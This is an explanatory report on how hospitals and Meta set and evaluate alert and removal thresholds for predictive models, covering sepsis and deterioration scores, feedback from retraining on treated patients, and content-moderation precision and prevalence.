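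The researchers tested the new model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each model's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new model and 7% to 14% for the old, an improvement that a threshold change alone could not have produced.

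| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Precision at that score | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

To reach the same sensitivity, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, although both had trained the model on local patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold to reduce its false alarms, it would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Comparing precision between hospitals can also mislead. MetroHealth's model was the best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but it had lower precision than Emory's, in part because sepsis was about half as common at MetroHealth.

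Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The researchers calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The model gave no usable warning for them, though doctors may have recognised many of them as seriously ill on arrival.

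A second group of missing cases is harder to count. Under the study's definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. A case that both the model and the doctors overlook therefore does not appear in the data as a miss, which is another example of selective labels.

### UCSF's oxygen alarm

UCSF Health in San Francisco had a similar problem with pulse oximeters, sensors that measure blood oxygen through the skin. They produced an average of 58 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day. Wendy Horton, the president of UCSF's adult services, explained in Becker's Hospital Review that a clinical team lowered the alarm limit from 92% oxygen saturation to 88%. The limit is a fixed number on a monitor and involves no AI. Because low readings are the dangerous ones, lowering the limit reduces alarms.

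The team first analysed the alarms from the old limit. In 70% of them, the patient's oxygen never fell below 88%, and half ended within 30 seconds. Waiting for a reading below 88% delayed detection by 11 seconds. Based on these figures, the new limit would remove 70% of alarms, leaving about 17 per patient per day, and delay the others only slightly.

UCSF could estimate all this in advance because a monitor measures oxygen whether or not an alarm sounds. The monitor still records readings between 88% and 92% after the change, so the hospital can check what happens to patients in that range and restore the old limit if necessary. In the four-group example, by contrast, the operator can no longer observe a group once the threshold passes it.

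The figures don't rule out every risk. The 11-second delay applies to patients whose oxygen drops through both limits. A patient whose oxygen settles at 90% for several hours would have set off the old alarm but will never set off the new one. This may matter, depending on the patient's condition, which can't be determined by counting readings below 88%. Horton writes that 70% of the alarms never led to true clinical deterioration, but the analysis Horton describes shows only that oxygen stayed at or above 88%.

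Sensor errors also matter more at a lower limit. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research showing that pulse oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. If a sensor reads three points too high, an alarm set at 88% sounds only when the true level falls below 85%. The old limit left more room for such errors, so a hospital that lowers the limit should compare results across patient groups.

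UCSF began with two units at its main adult hospital. Bedside nurses helped carry out the change, and staff tracked patient harm and escalations (calls for more urgent care) as they happened. The team also checked charts to see that doctors' orders specified the new limit, and paged the responsible clinicians to correct any that didn't. Without those checks, the pilot might have seemed safe only because many monitors were still using the old limit.

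But small pilots can miss rare harms. If such a pilot included 500 patients and found no harmful delays, the true rate could still be as high as about six in 1,000, using the standard bound for an audit that finds nothing. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep tracking harm as the change spreads, and to decide beforehand how much harm would lead them to reverse it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend such criteria, with responses that include restoring the earlier setting. Horton's account does not mention one.

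Horton treats the 70% cut in alarms as clear but lists earlier detection and better patient outcomes among the results UCSF is still monitoring. The hospital was already extending the new limit to other units. The evidence so far supports the claim that UCSF removed many alarms with only a small expected delay, but it does not yet show that patients did better.

### The Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

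In the RWJBarnabas study, Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared patient outcomes from hospital stays before and after the group introduced the Epic Deterioration Index with automatic calls at a score of 60. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

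The study reports the change in mortality as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. The raw percentages give odds of 0.30 before and 0.23 after, a ratio of 0.76. Adjusting for differences between the patients gives a ratio of 0.82, an 18% reduction in the odds of death. The smaller reduction after adjustment suggests that some of the raw improvement arose because the later patients were at lower risk to begin with.

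A before-and-after comparison can show that mortality fell when the hospitals introduced the system, and researchers can adjust for differences they measured. But anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the severity of seasonal infections, could also have contributed. Researchers usually address this by looking at similar patients whom the system should not have affected.

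Patients who scored 55 to 59 were just below the threshold for triggering a call. Their mortality hardly changed, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026), a summary of the study. If hospital care had improved for everyone, these patients should have benefited too. This makes a general improvement a less likely explanation, although these patients are still less sick than most of those above the threshold.

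After the rollout, staff may have recorded vital signs more often and so detected high scores in milder patients, which would lower mortality in the high-risk group without saving anyone. For example, if 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die and closer monitoring adds 200 milder patients, of whom 10 die, the group's mortality falls from 23.1% to 20.1%. But a general rise in recorded scores would also have moved the sickest patients out of the 55-to-59 group and milder ones into it, lowering its mortality too. The odds ratio of 0.99 gives no sign of such a drop.

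The study can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of the changes introduced with it. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record system and automatic calls. Andy Anderson, a co-author of the study, told Southwick (2026, *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*) in an interview that the hospitals had also organised their rapid response teams in a standard way, with a full team available around the clock. A hospital that uses the same software and threshold but has no team ready to respond should not expect the same result.

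*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) isolated the effect of the alert more directly, using a regression discontinuity design at Stanford's hospital, where the index triggered an alert at 65. Patients who score just under 65 are almost as ill as those who score just over it, but only the second group triggers an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65 and the patients' other characteristics don't, the alert is probably responsible. The study included 9,938 patients and found that the intervention reduced the risk of an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points.

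Such a result is especially useful for choosing a threshold because it concerns patients close to the cut-off. If alerts still help those patients, the hospital has a reason to try a slightly lower threshold, provided the benefit justifies the extra work. The result is much weaker evidence about patients who score 50. It also shows that a count of rapid response calls is a poor target for tuning, since Stanford counted these calls as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas used them to help patients.

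Neither study compared different thresholds. A hospital could do so by randomly choosing which patients with scores of 55 to 59 trigger a call, then comparing deaths, transfers and staff workload.

### What RWJBarnabas knew about misses

The threshold of 60 came from a validation exercise that began in February 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, leaders wanted to know how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the appropriate patients. Both questions concern patients who triggered an alert. The leaders then adjusted the system for "oversensitivity" and piloted it at one hospital before testing it at three more. Anderson told Southwick that the group wanted to avoid under-alerting as well as too many rapid responses, but the account does not mention a count of patients who deteriorated without an alert.

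Hospitals can measure missed cases more easily than most operators of alert systems, because a death or a transfer to intensive care enters the patient's record whether or not an alert came first. For any proposed threshold, a hospital can list the patients who died or needed intensive care without ever reaching it. At RWJBarnabas, a threshold of 60 misses patients who died after their scores peaked at 55 to 59, whereas a threshold of 55 would have flagged them. Comparing those deaths with the number of extra calls at 55 would show the tradeoff in staying at 60, but not how many of the patients an earlier visit would have saved.

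UCSF had the readings it needed for a similar calculation before it changed its oxygen limit. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in response to complaints from nurses, who could report the alerts they received but not the cases the model had missed. Staff complaints are good evidence that a system takes up too much of their attention, but weak evidence about where the threshold should be. A hospital that relies on them will tend to raise the threshold.

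RWJBarnabas is now studying patients whose scores rise quickly, hoping to reach them before their scores cross 60. A rule based on the speed of the rise could catch some of the patients the current threshold misses without lowering it for everyone. To test the rule, the hospitals will need records of patients who deteriorated without a call, and some of the most useful records will be of patients who recovered because staff treated them in time.

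## Patient-risk models retrained on patients they helped to treat

Hospitals that use a warning score collect many records of patients who had alarming test results but recovered because staff treated them in time. A model retrained on enough of these records will rate the same test results as less dangerous than they are without treatment. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls each outcome changed by treatment a label inversion. The records are permanent, so they can also bias models that other developers build years later.

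### How a successful warning lowers the next score

In this hypothetical example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year with the same warning signs. Without extra treatment, 40% of them deteriorate, and treatment cuts this to 10%. The alert threshold is a predicted risk of 20%. The first model, trained on records from before the hospital had alerts, predicts a 40% risk for these patients. Staff treat all of them, and 100 deteriorate instead of 400.

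The developers then retrain the model on that year's records. The new score is 10%, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop and 400 patients deteriorate the following year. Retraining on that bad year restores the 40% score and the alerts. If the developers always use the latest year's records, good and bad years alternate.

Retraining on all past records delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the records include one year from before the alerts began, their average risk falls from 40% to 17.5% after three years of successful treatment, and the alerts stop in the fourth year. From then on, the alerts are off one year in three. Over the long run, 20% of patients deteriorate, twice as many as if the hospital had never retrained the model.

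Both scores are accurate, but they measure different risks. The 10% score is the risk for patients who trigger an alert and receive treatment, and the 40% score is the risk for patients left untreated. The cost rule for setting a threshold requires the 40% score because the rule compares acting with not acting.

The damage also grows as staff treat more of the flagged patients. If they treat half, the recorded risk is 25% and the alerts continue, but if they treat 90%, the recorded risk is 13% and the alerts stop.

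An operator can make the same mistake without retraining the model. Only 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the first year precede a deterioration, so precision appears to be 10%, and the other 900 look like false alarms and seem to justify a higher threshold. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes this bias for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. If doctors arrange follow-up for patients with high scores, the model's measured precision falls.

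*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) argues that intensive care is especially prone to this problem because doctors there use predictions to change treatment before the predicted event. In one example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall. A routine check of the model then finds fewer cases of low blood pressure than it predicted. The more effective the treatment, the more the model seems to overestimate risk, and the hospital may switch off a model that is helping patients.

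They recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If clinicians follow it often and accuracy has fallen, the fall may be a sign of success or may mean that the model has become outdated, and adherence alone can't distinguish the two. Davis and colleagues met a similar ambiguity at Vanderbilt with LACE+, a readmission-prediction model that the hospital uses to judge quality of care. In the last year of a four-year evaluation, readmissions may have started to fall relative to the predictions, either because care had improved or because the model had become less accurate.

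### When a prediction of death leads to less treatment

A prediction can also come true because doctors act on it. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might reserve it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Suppose a model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model, and its estimate for these patients falls to 0%.

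In the alert example, the error eventually shows up in the records as a surge of deteriorating patients, but here the records only confirm the prediction. If better machines raised survival with ECMO to 30%, the hospital would not find out, because no transplant patient would receive ECMO. This is the selective-labels problem again, since the records lack outcomes for the untried treatment.

The 10% rule also assumes that the patients most likely to die benefit least from treatment. That may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a stem-cell patient might be very likely to die and still benefit from ECMO. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how such loops could work but not how common the loops are.

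van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model of this kind can do harm while its accuracy holds steady or improves. Their main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone decides to spare the patients with the shortest expected survival from side effects. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who gain most from it.

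In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. If the policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, only 20 of them survive. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more and survivors are easier to tell from the rest.

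Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the combinations:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a poor outlook | None | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a poor outlook | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | None | Benefit | Harm |
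| Those with a good outlook | All | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital warning score most resembles the first row, where a fall in AUC indicates success. However, the table holds only if the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose it for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without a proper trial, and don't recommend it for evaluating new ones.

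Calibration is no safer as a test. They proved that, under the same conditions, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either the hospital treats patients as it did before or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. In the alert example, the first model's 40% score no longer matches the recorded 10% because the alerts work, so a hospital that insisted on stable calibration would reject the model.

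### Repeated retraining in a simulation

Vaid and colleagues tested how much damage retraining does, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They published the study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. Their main experiment used the Boston records to predict death after admission to intensive care.

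They divided the records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period and applied it to the next. To imitate successful treatment, they changed a share of the deaths the model had correctly predicted to survivals. They then retrained the model with the altered records included, reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and moved on to the next period.

The researchers measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. When treatment prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. Out of every 1,000 survivors, the model would flag 730 instead of 560. AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity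 in the published study fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

Retraining stopped the alerts in the constructed example, but here it produced more false alarms, because the researchers reset the threshold each time to hold sensitivity at 90%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so a hospital that kept its old threshold would probably have missed more deaths. Resetting the threshold was still imperfect protection, because a threshold chosen on one period's records gave widely varying sensitivity and specificity on new patients.

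A 39% loss is surprisingly large for a 5% change in the recorded deaths. Part of it may come from a second assumption in the main experiment, that staff neglect some patients with low scores. The experiment therefore turned 1% of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths. A model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to lower its threshold to reach these patients, which reduces its specificity. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell by 20% when treatment prevented 5% of predicted deaths and by 31% when it prevented 50%, a modest increase for a tenfold rise in successful treatment. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but the 39% loss cannot be attributed to successful treatment alone.

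A hospital's model can also spoil the training data for another model even if the first is never retrained, and the second model's developers might not know that the first exists. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which often precedes death. They then trained a new model to predict death, using the records of patients the first model had helped. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. Preventing half of the correctly predicted injuries removed 185 of those deaths and lowered the new model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.54.

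All these effects depend on an artificial rule for changing outcomes, and no patient received different care. The simulation shows that modest success at preventing the outcome could damage a model, but hospitals would need their own estimates of how often warnings prevent it. The researchers therefore advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each site before using it, according to ACP Internist.

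### Where retraining helped

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, by Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), found that retraining improved a model that predicts, from what the first nurse recorded, whether the hospital will admit an emergency patient. The data covered 589,310 visits to a hospital emergency department in Perth, Western Australia. The researchers trained the model on visits from 2016 and 2017, then replayed the visits from 2018 to 2023 with and without retraining.

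The original model's average AUC was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave almost the same result, 0.892. Retraining every six months also cut the average daily error in predicted bed numbers from 7.4 to 4.0. Patients' presenting complaints and the time since their last visit had changed considerably over the years, so a model fixed in 2017 no longer reflected the department's current patients.

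The model could not have affected the outcomes in this study, because the admissions had already happened and no doctor or bed manager saw a prediction. Retraining could therefore correct for changes in the patients without picking up any effect of the model. The study is good evidence that a model goes out of date if it isn't retrained, but it doesn't test the feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated.

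The model might create only weak feedback in actual use, because the hospital would add up its predictions to plan beds, not use them to decide which patients get a bed. A forecast of a full hospital could still make doctors more willing to send borderline patients home. Williams and colleagues say the model needs testing in practice. Although AUC improved, the error in predicted bed numbers grew over the six years, even for the retrained models.

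Showing doctors their patients' predicted risk of emergency admission can affect whether those patients are admitted. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, the plan for a study of British general practices, notes that emergency admissions increased in South Wales after practices there began using such scores. Scotland has a similar national score, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version trained on the records of about 4.8 million residents. Earlier versions were already in use, so some of those records may reflect care that an older score prompted. The new version predicted admissions better than the old ones, but this can't show how much the old scores had changed who was admitted.

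### Checking the model against untreated patients

The simplest way to avoid outcomes altered by treatment is to exclude the treated patients. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach for TREWS, the sepsis system whose confirmed alerts were associated with lower mortality. TREWS estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone, so a hospital can compare that estimate with what happens to patients who receive only standard care.

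These patients mostly have low scores, so their average outcome is weak evidence about the patients who matter most. The researchers propose checking calibration separately at each level of risk.

This check works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, after allowing for other recorded factors that influence treatment, doctors' choices among patients with the same score are unrelated to how those patients would fare untreated. This assumption fails if doctors first treat the patients who look sicker than their scores suggest. The check can still detect a change in risk under the second assumption, which is that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose only 30% of the untreated patients scored at 40% deteriorate, because doctors have picked out the sickest for treatment. If that figure later drops to 20% while doctors' habits stay the same, the real risk has probably changed.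 But clinicians' response to TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so the bias may well shift as their trust changes.

Monitoring untreated patients does not withhold treatment from anyone, which is its main ethical advantage, but it detects faults slowly. When clinicians follow a model closely, few high-risk patients go untreated, so a fault in the model's predictions for that group can take a long time to find, and patients depend on the faulty model in the meantime.

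### Weighting by the chance of treatment

A hospital that wants an average for all its patients can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Each untreated patient's weight is one divided by that patient's probability of going untreated. Auditors use the same calculation to scale up from a sample.

In a hypothetical population, 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of readmission and 1,000 have a 5% risk. Doctors arrange follow-up for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among those without follow-up, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 45 of 900 low-risk patients return to hospital. Their unweighted readmission rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. Counting each high-risk patient ten times and each low-risk patient 1.11 times gives 450 readmissions in 2,000, or 22.5%, which is the rate the whole population would have without follow-up.

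The calculation requires the right probabilities, so the hospital must have recorded everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Each kind of patient must also have had some chance of going untreated. If doctors arranged follow-up for 99% of the high-risk group, the estimate would rest on ten patients. By chance alone, between one and seven of them might return, so the estimated risk could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. If doctors treated everyone, there would be no untreated patients to weight.

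In simulations by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, weighting failed to detect a fault at all when clinicians trusted the model highly, even though the researchers supplied the true probabilities. Weighting depends on clinicians ignoring the model some of the time, so it is poorly suited to a model they have good reason to follow.

Hospitals can make the probabilities known by choosing treatment partly at random. In the readmission study, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this by favouring the recommended treatment but always leaving some chance of the other. They found faults sooner when the faults affected patients with follow-up, but later when they affected patients without it, because randomisation moved patients from the second group to the first. Randomising may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment when its benefit is uncertain, but it would be much harder to defend for antibiotics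 when sepsis is suspected.

The quickest method in that study that accounted for treatment used no weights. It checked whether the model's predictions were too extreme for particular groups of patients, given the treatment each had received. With ordinary hospital records, the method still requires the reasons for treatment, and a small group for which the model was never accurate can trigger an alarm.

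### Holding out some patients from alerts

A holdout set is a random group of patients for whom the hospital produces no risk score, so that the model can't affect their care. Developers train the next version on this group alone. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) stresses that the hospital has to create the group deliberately. It can't use patients who had a score but went untreated, because doctors may have had reasons for not treating them.

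In the alert example, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about 40 deteriorations in that group instead of 10. The hospital would therefore accept about 30 extra deteriorations a year to keep measuring the untreated risk. The estimate would usually fall between 31% and 50%, above the 20% threshold. Holding out 20 patients would lead to only about six extra deteriorations, but the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 20% to 60%. There would be fewer extra deteriorations if doctors recognised some of the held-out patients without an alert, because doctors who don't see the score can still treat them.

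*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares a random holdout to a clinical trial and warns that patients in it lose any benefit the score brings. The 2022 paper responds that a holdout limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to a small group, while the alternatives spread it across everyone. The example supports using a holdout rather than retraining carelessly, which causes an average of 100 extra cases a year with pooled records and 150 with only the latest year's. But leaving the model alone causes no extra cases as long as the untreated risk stays at 40%, so the case for a holdout depends on how likely that risk is to change and how soon the hospital would otherwise notice.

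### Recording who was treated and why

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record when a prediction changes a patient's care. This withholds nothing from patients but adds work for staff. They also warn that a hospital might have to stop using a model until it has software that can keep the record.

Recording which patients received treatment because of a prediction doesn't repair the data on its own. When the researchers gave the retrained model this information, it relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Dropping those patients from the data helped in some respects but did not restore the lost specificity. Dropping them also discards many of the sickest patients. In the alert example, it would remove every patient with the warning signs, leaving no data for estimating their risk.

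The hospital could make better use of the record by training a model to estimate each patient's risk both with and without treatment. For the patients in the example, these estimates would be 10% with treatment and 40% without, and the hospital would base its alerts on the 40%. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. It also helps with the ECMO problem, because doctors can see how much a treatment is likely to change a patient's chances, not only that the chances are poor.

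Such a model ideally learns from a randomised trial. With ordinary records, developers again have to assume that they know all the important reasons for treatment, which is doubtful when a doctor acts on how ill someone looks. Trials can also compare whole wards or hospitals with and without a model to measure directly whether patients do better. Trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that they can take several years, by which time the model may need replacing. A hospital that can't run a trial or justify a holdout can keep the original model unchanged and watch for shifts in its patients, but the model's estimate of the untreated risk will slowly go out of date.

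## Meta's higher thresholds for automatic content removal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can measure its errors more easily than a hospital, which can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Removing a post doesn't change whether it broke the rules, so reviewers can check both removed posts and those left up. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require higher confidence before its software removed a post, and it has since published estimates of both mistaken removals and missed violations.

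### From a score to a removal

Meta (2022) explains that one AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system decides what to do about it. That system can delete the post, demote it so fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. When a new model has low confidence, reviewers make the final decision, and the model learns from their decisions.

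Suppose the software deletes posts that score above 90% and sends those between 70% and 90% to reviewers. If Meta raises the deletion threshold to 95%, posts between 90% and 95% go to reviewers instead. Reviewers may still remove most of them, but any they don't have time to check stay up. The effect of a higher threshold therefore depends partly on how many reviewers there are.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the January announcement that the filters took down a lot of content they shouldn't have. Truth on the Market (2025) quotes him as saying the filters would now "require much higher confidence before taking down content", a trade-off that meant they would catch less. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta announced at the same time that it would drop some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, end fact-checking in the US and recommend more political content.

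According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and gave other classifiers more information. It also raised thresholds for automatic removal and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removing content. Meta would focus automated enforcement on illegal and high-severity content and rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, though it would continue to proactively hide bullying content from teenagers.

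The cost rule supports different thresholds for different content. If wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as leaving up one that breaks the rules, the software should remove a post only when the probability of a violation is above 80%. For images of child abuse, a miss is far worse than a wrongful removal, so the threshold should be much lower.

### Results since January 2025

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day. It estimated that, excluding its actions against large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the US. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

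Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook that quarter and 16.2 million on Instagram. The Facebook figure is roughly 400,000 a day, although Meta says wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything users produced.

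A software bug then briefly caused mistakes to more than double in the fourth quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The latest half-yearly data, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

Meta measures the harm that remains by its prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of content that breaks the rules. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed more:

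| Quarter | Violent content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and review workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
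| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first-quarter increase amounts to about 250,000 extra views of violent content per billion views. By mid-2026 the measured share was about three times its level at the end of 2024, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to say how much of that increase users actually experienced.

Meta says prevalence stayed broadly steady in most other categories. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of nudity rose for three quarters in a row in 2025, and Meta attributed the rises wholly or largely to changes in measurement. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, after Meta used large language models to find posts its older systems had missed. The drop came from better detection, which can reduce misses without lowering a threshold.

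### Fewer mistakes and higher precision

To estimate precision, reviewers judge whether items in a sample of the content Meta acted on broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta then uses precision and the number of removals to estimate the number of mistakes, which it calls false positive volume. If Meta removes 10 million items and precision is 90%, it has made 1 million mistakes.

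Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes doing this separately for each type of violation and adding up the results, because some types are far more common than others. Spam accounts for hundreds of millions of removals a quarter on Facebook, while violence and incitement accounts for fewer than 10 million. Overall precision can therefore be high even when many removals in a smaller category are wrong. If 92% of 300 million spam removals and only 50% of 8 million violence and incitement removals were correct, overall precision would still be 91%.

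The number of mistakes can fall even when the system does not become more accurate. In this constructed example, a company starts with a million removals, of which 150,000 are mistakes, and halves the mistakes in three ways.

| Change | Removals | Mistakes | Precision | Violating posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 85% | 850,000 |
| Cancel half the removals at random | 500,000 | 75,000 | 85% | 425,000 |
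| Raise the threshold | 750,000 | 75,000 | 90% | 675,000 |
| Use a better classifier | 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 92.5% | 925,000 |

Cancelling removals at random halves the wrongful ones but leaves precision unchanged. Raising the threshold does better because it cancels the removals with the lowest confidence scores. It still spares 75,000 posts that don't break the rules at the expense of leaving up 175,000 that do, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least 2.3 times as bad as a miss. Only the better classifier reduces both wrongful removals and misses.

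Meta's figures suggest that much of the fall in US mistakes came from removing less content. If mistakes made up 20% of US removals at first, the top of Meta's December estimate, and 10% afterwards, higher precision alone would halve the number of mistakes, and removals would also have to halve to produce a 75% reduction. If the share was 10% all along, the whole reduction would come from removing less. This calculation is rough because Meta's later precision figures are global and its December estimate excluded spam attacks.

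Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Engadget adds that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% cut in mistakes.

### Why prevalence can reveal misses

Meta also reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025. Both would likely fall if the company removed fewer posts, and neither is a good measure of how many violating posts it missed. Most of these appeals come from people whose posts Meta took down. Users can also report a post that stayed up and appeal if Meta leaves it there, but a missed post that nobody reports can't lead to an appeal.

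The company recognised this problem years before it changed its thresholds. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it. By 2021, more than 97% of the hate speech that Facebook removed was found by software before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that this rate doesn't show what the company misses, because it covers only removed content.

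Prevalence works like an audit sample, except that Meta samples views rather than posts. Reviewers label the content in each sampled view, whether or not software or a user has flagged it. If 9 in every 10,000 views show violent content that breaks the rules, the prevalence of that content is 0.09%. Sampling views gives more weight to widely seen posts, so a missed post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

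Violations are so rare that the samples must be large. With simple random sampling, reviewers would need to label about a million views to narrow an estimate to the range 0.06–0.07%. Meta therefore samples more heavily from some places where violations are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, where software samples risky and widely seen content more heavily and a language model labels the samples. The calculation corrects for the uneven sampling, so the estimate remains unbiased.

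Small labelling errors matter when violations are this rare. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 10,000 as a violation, they add 0.01 percentage points to prevalence, as much as the whole reported increase in bullying. Meta's measure also leaves out private messages.

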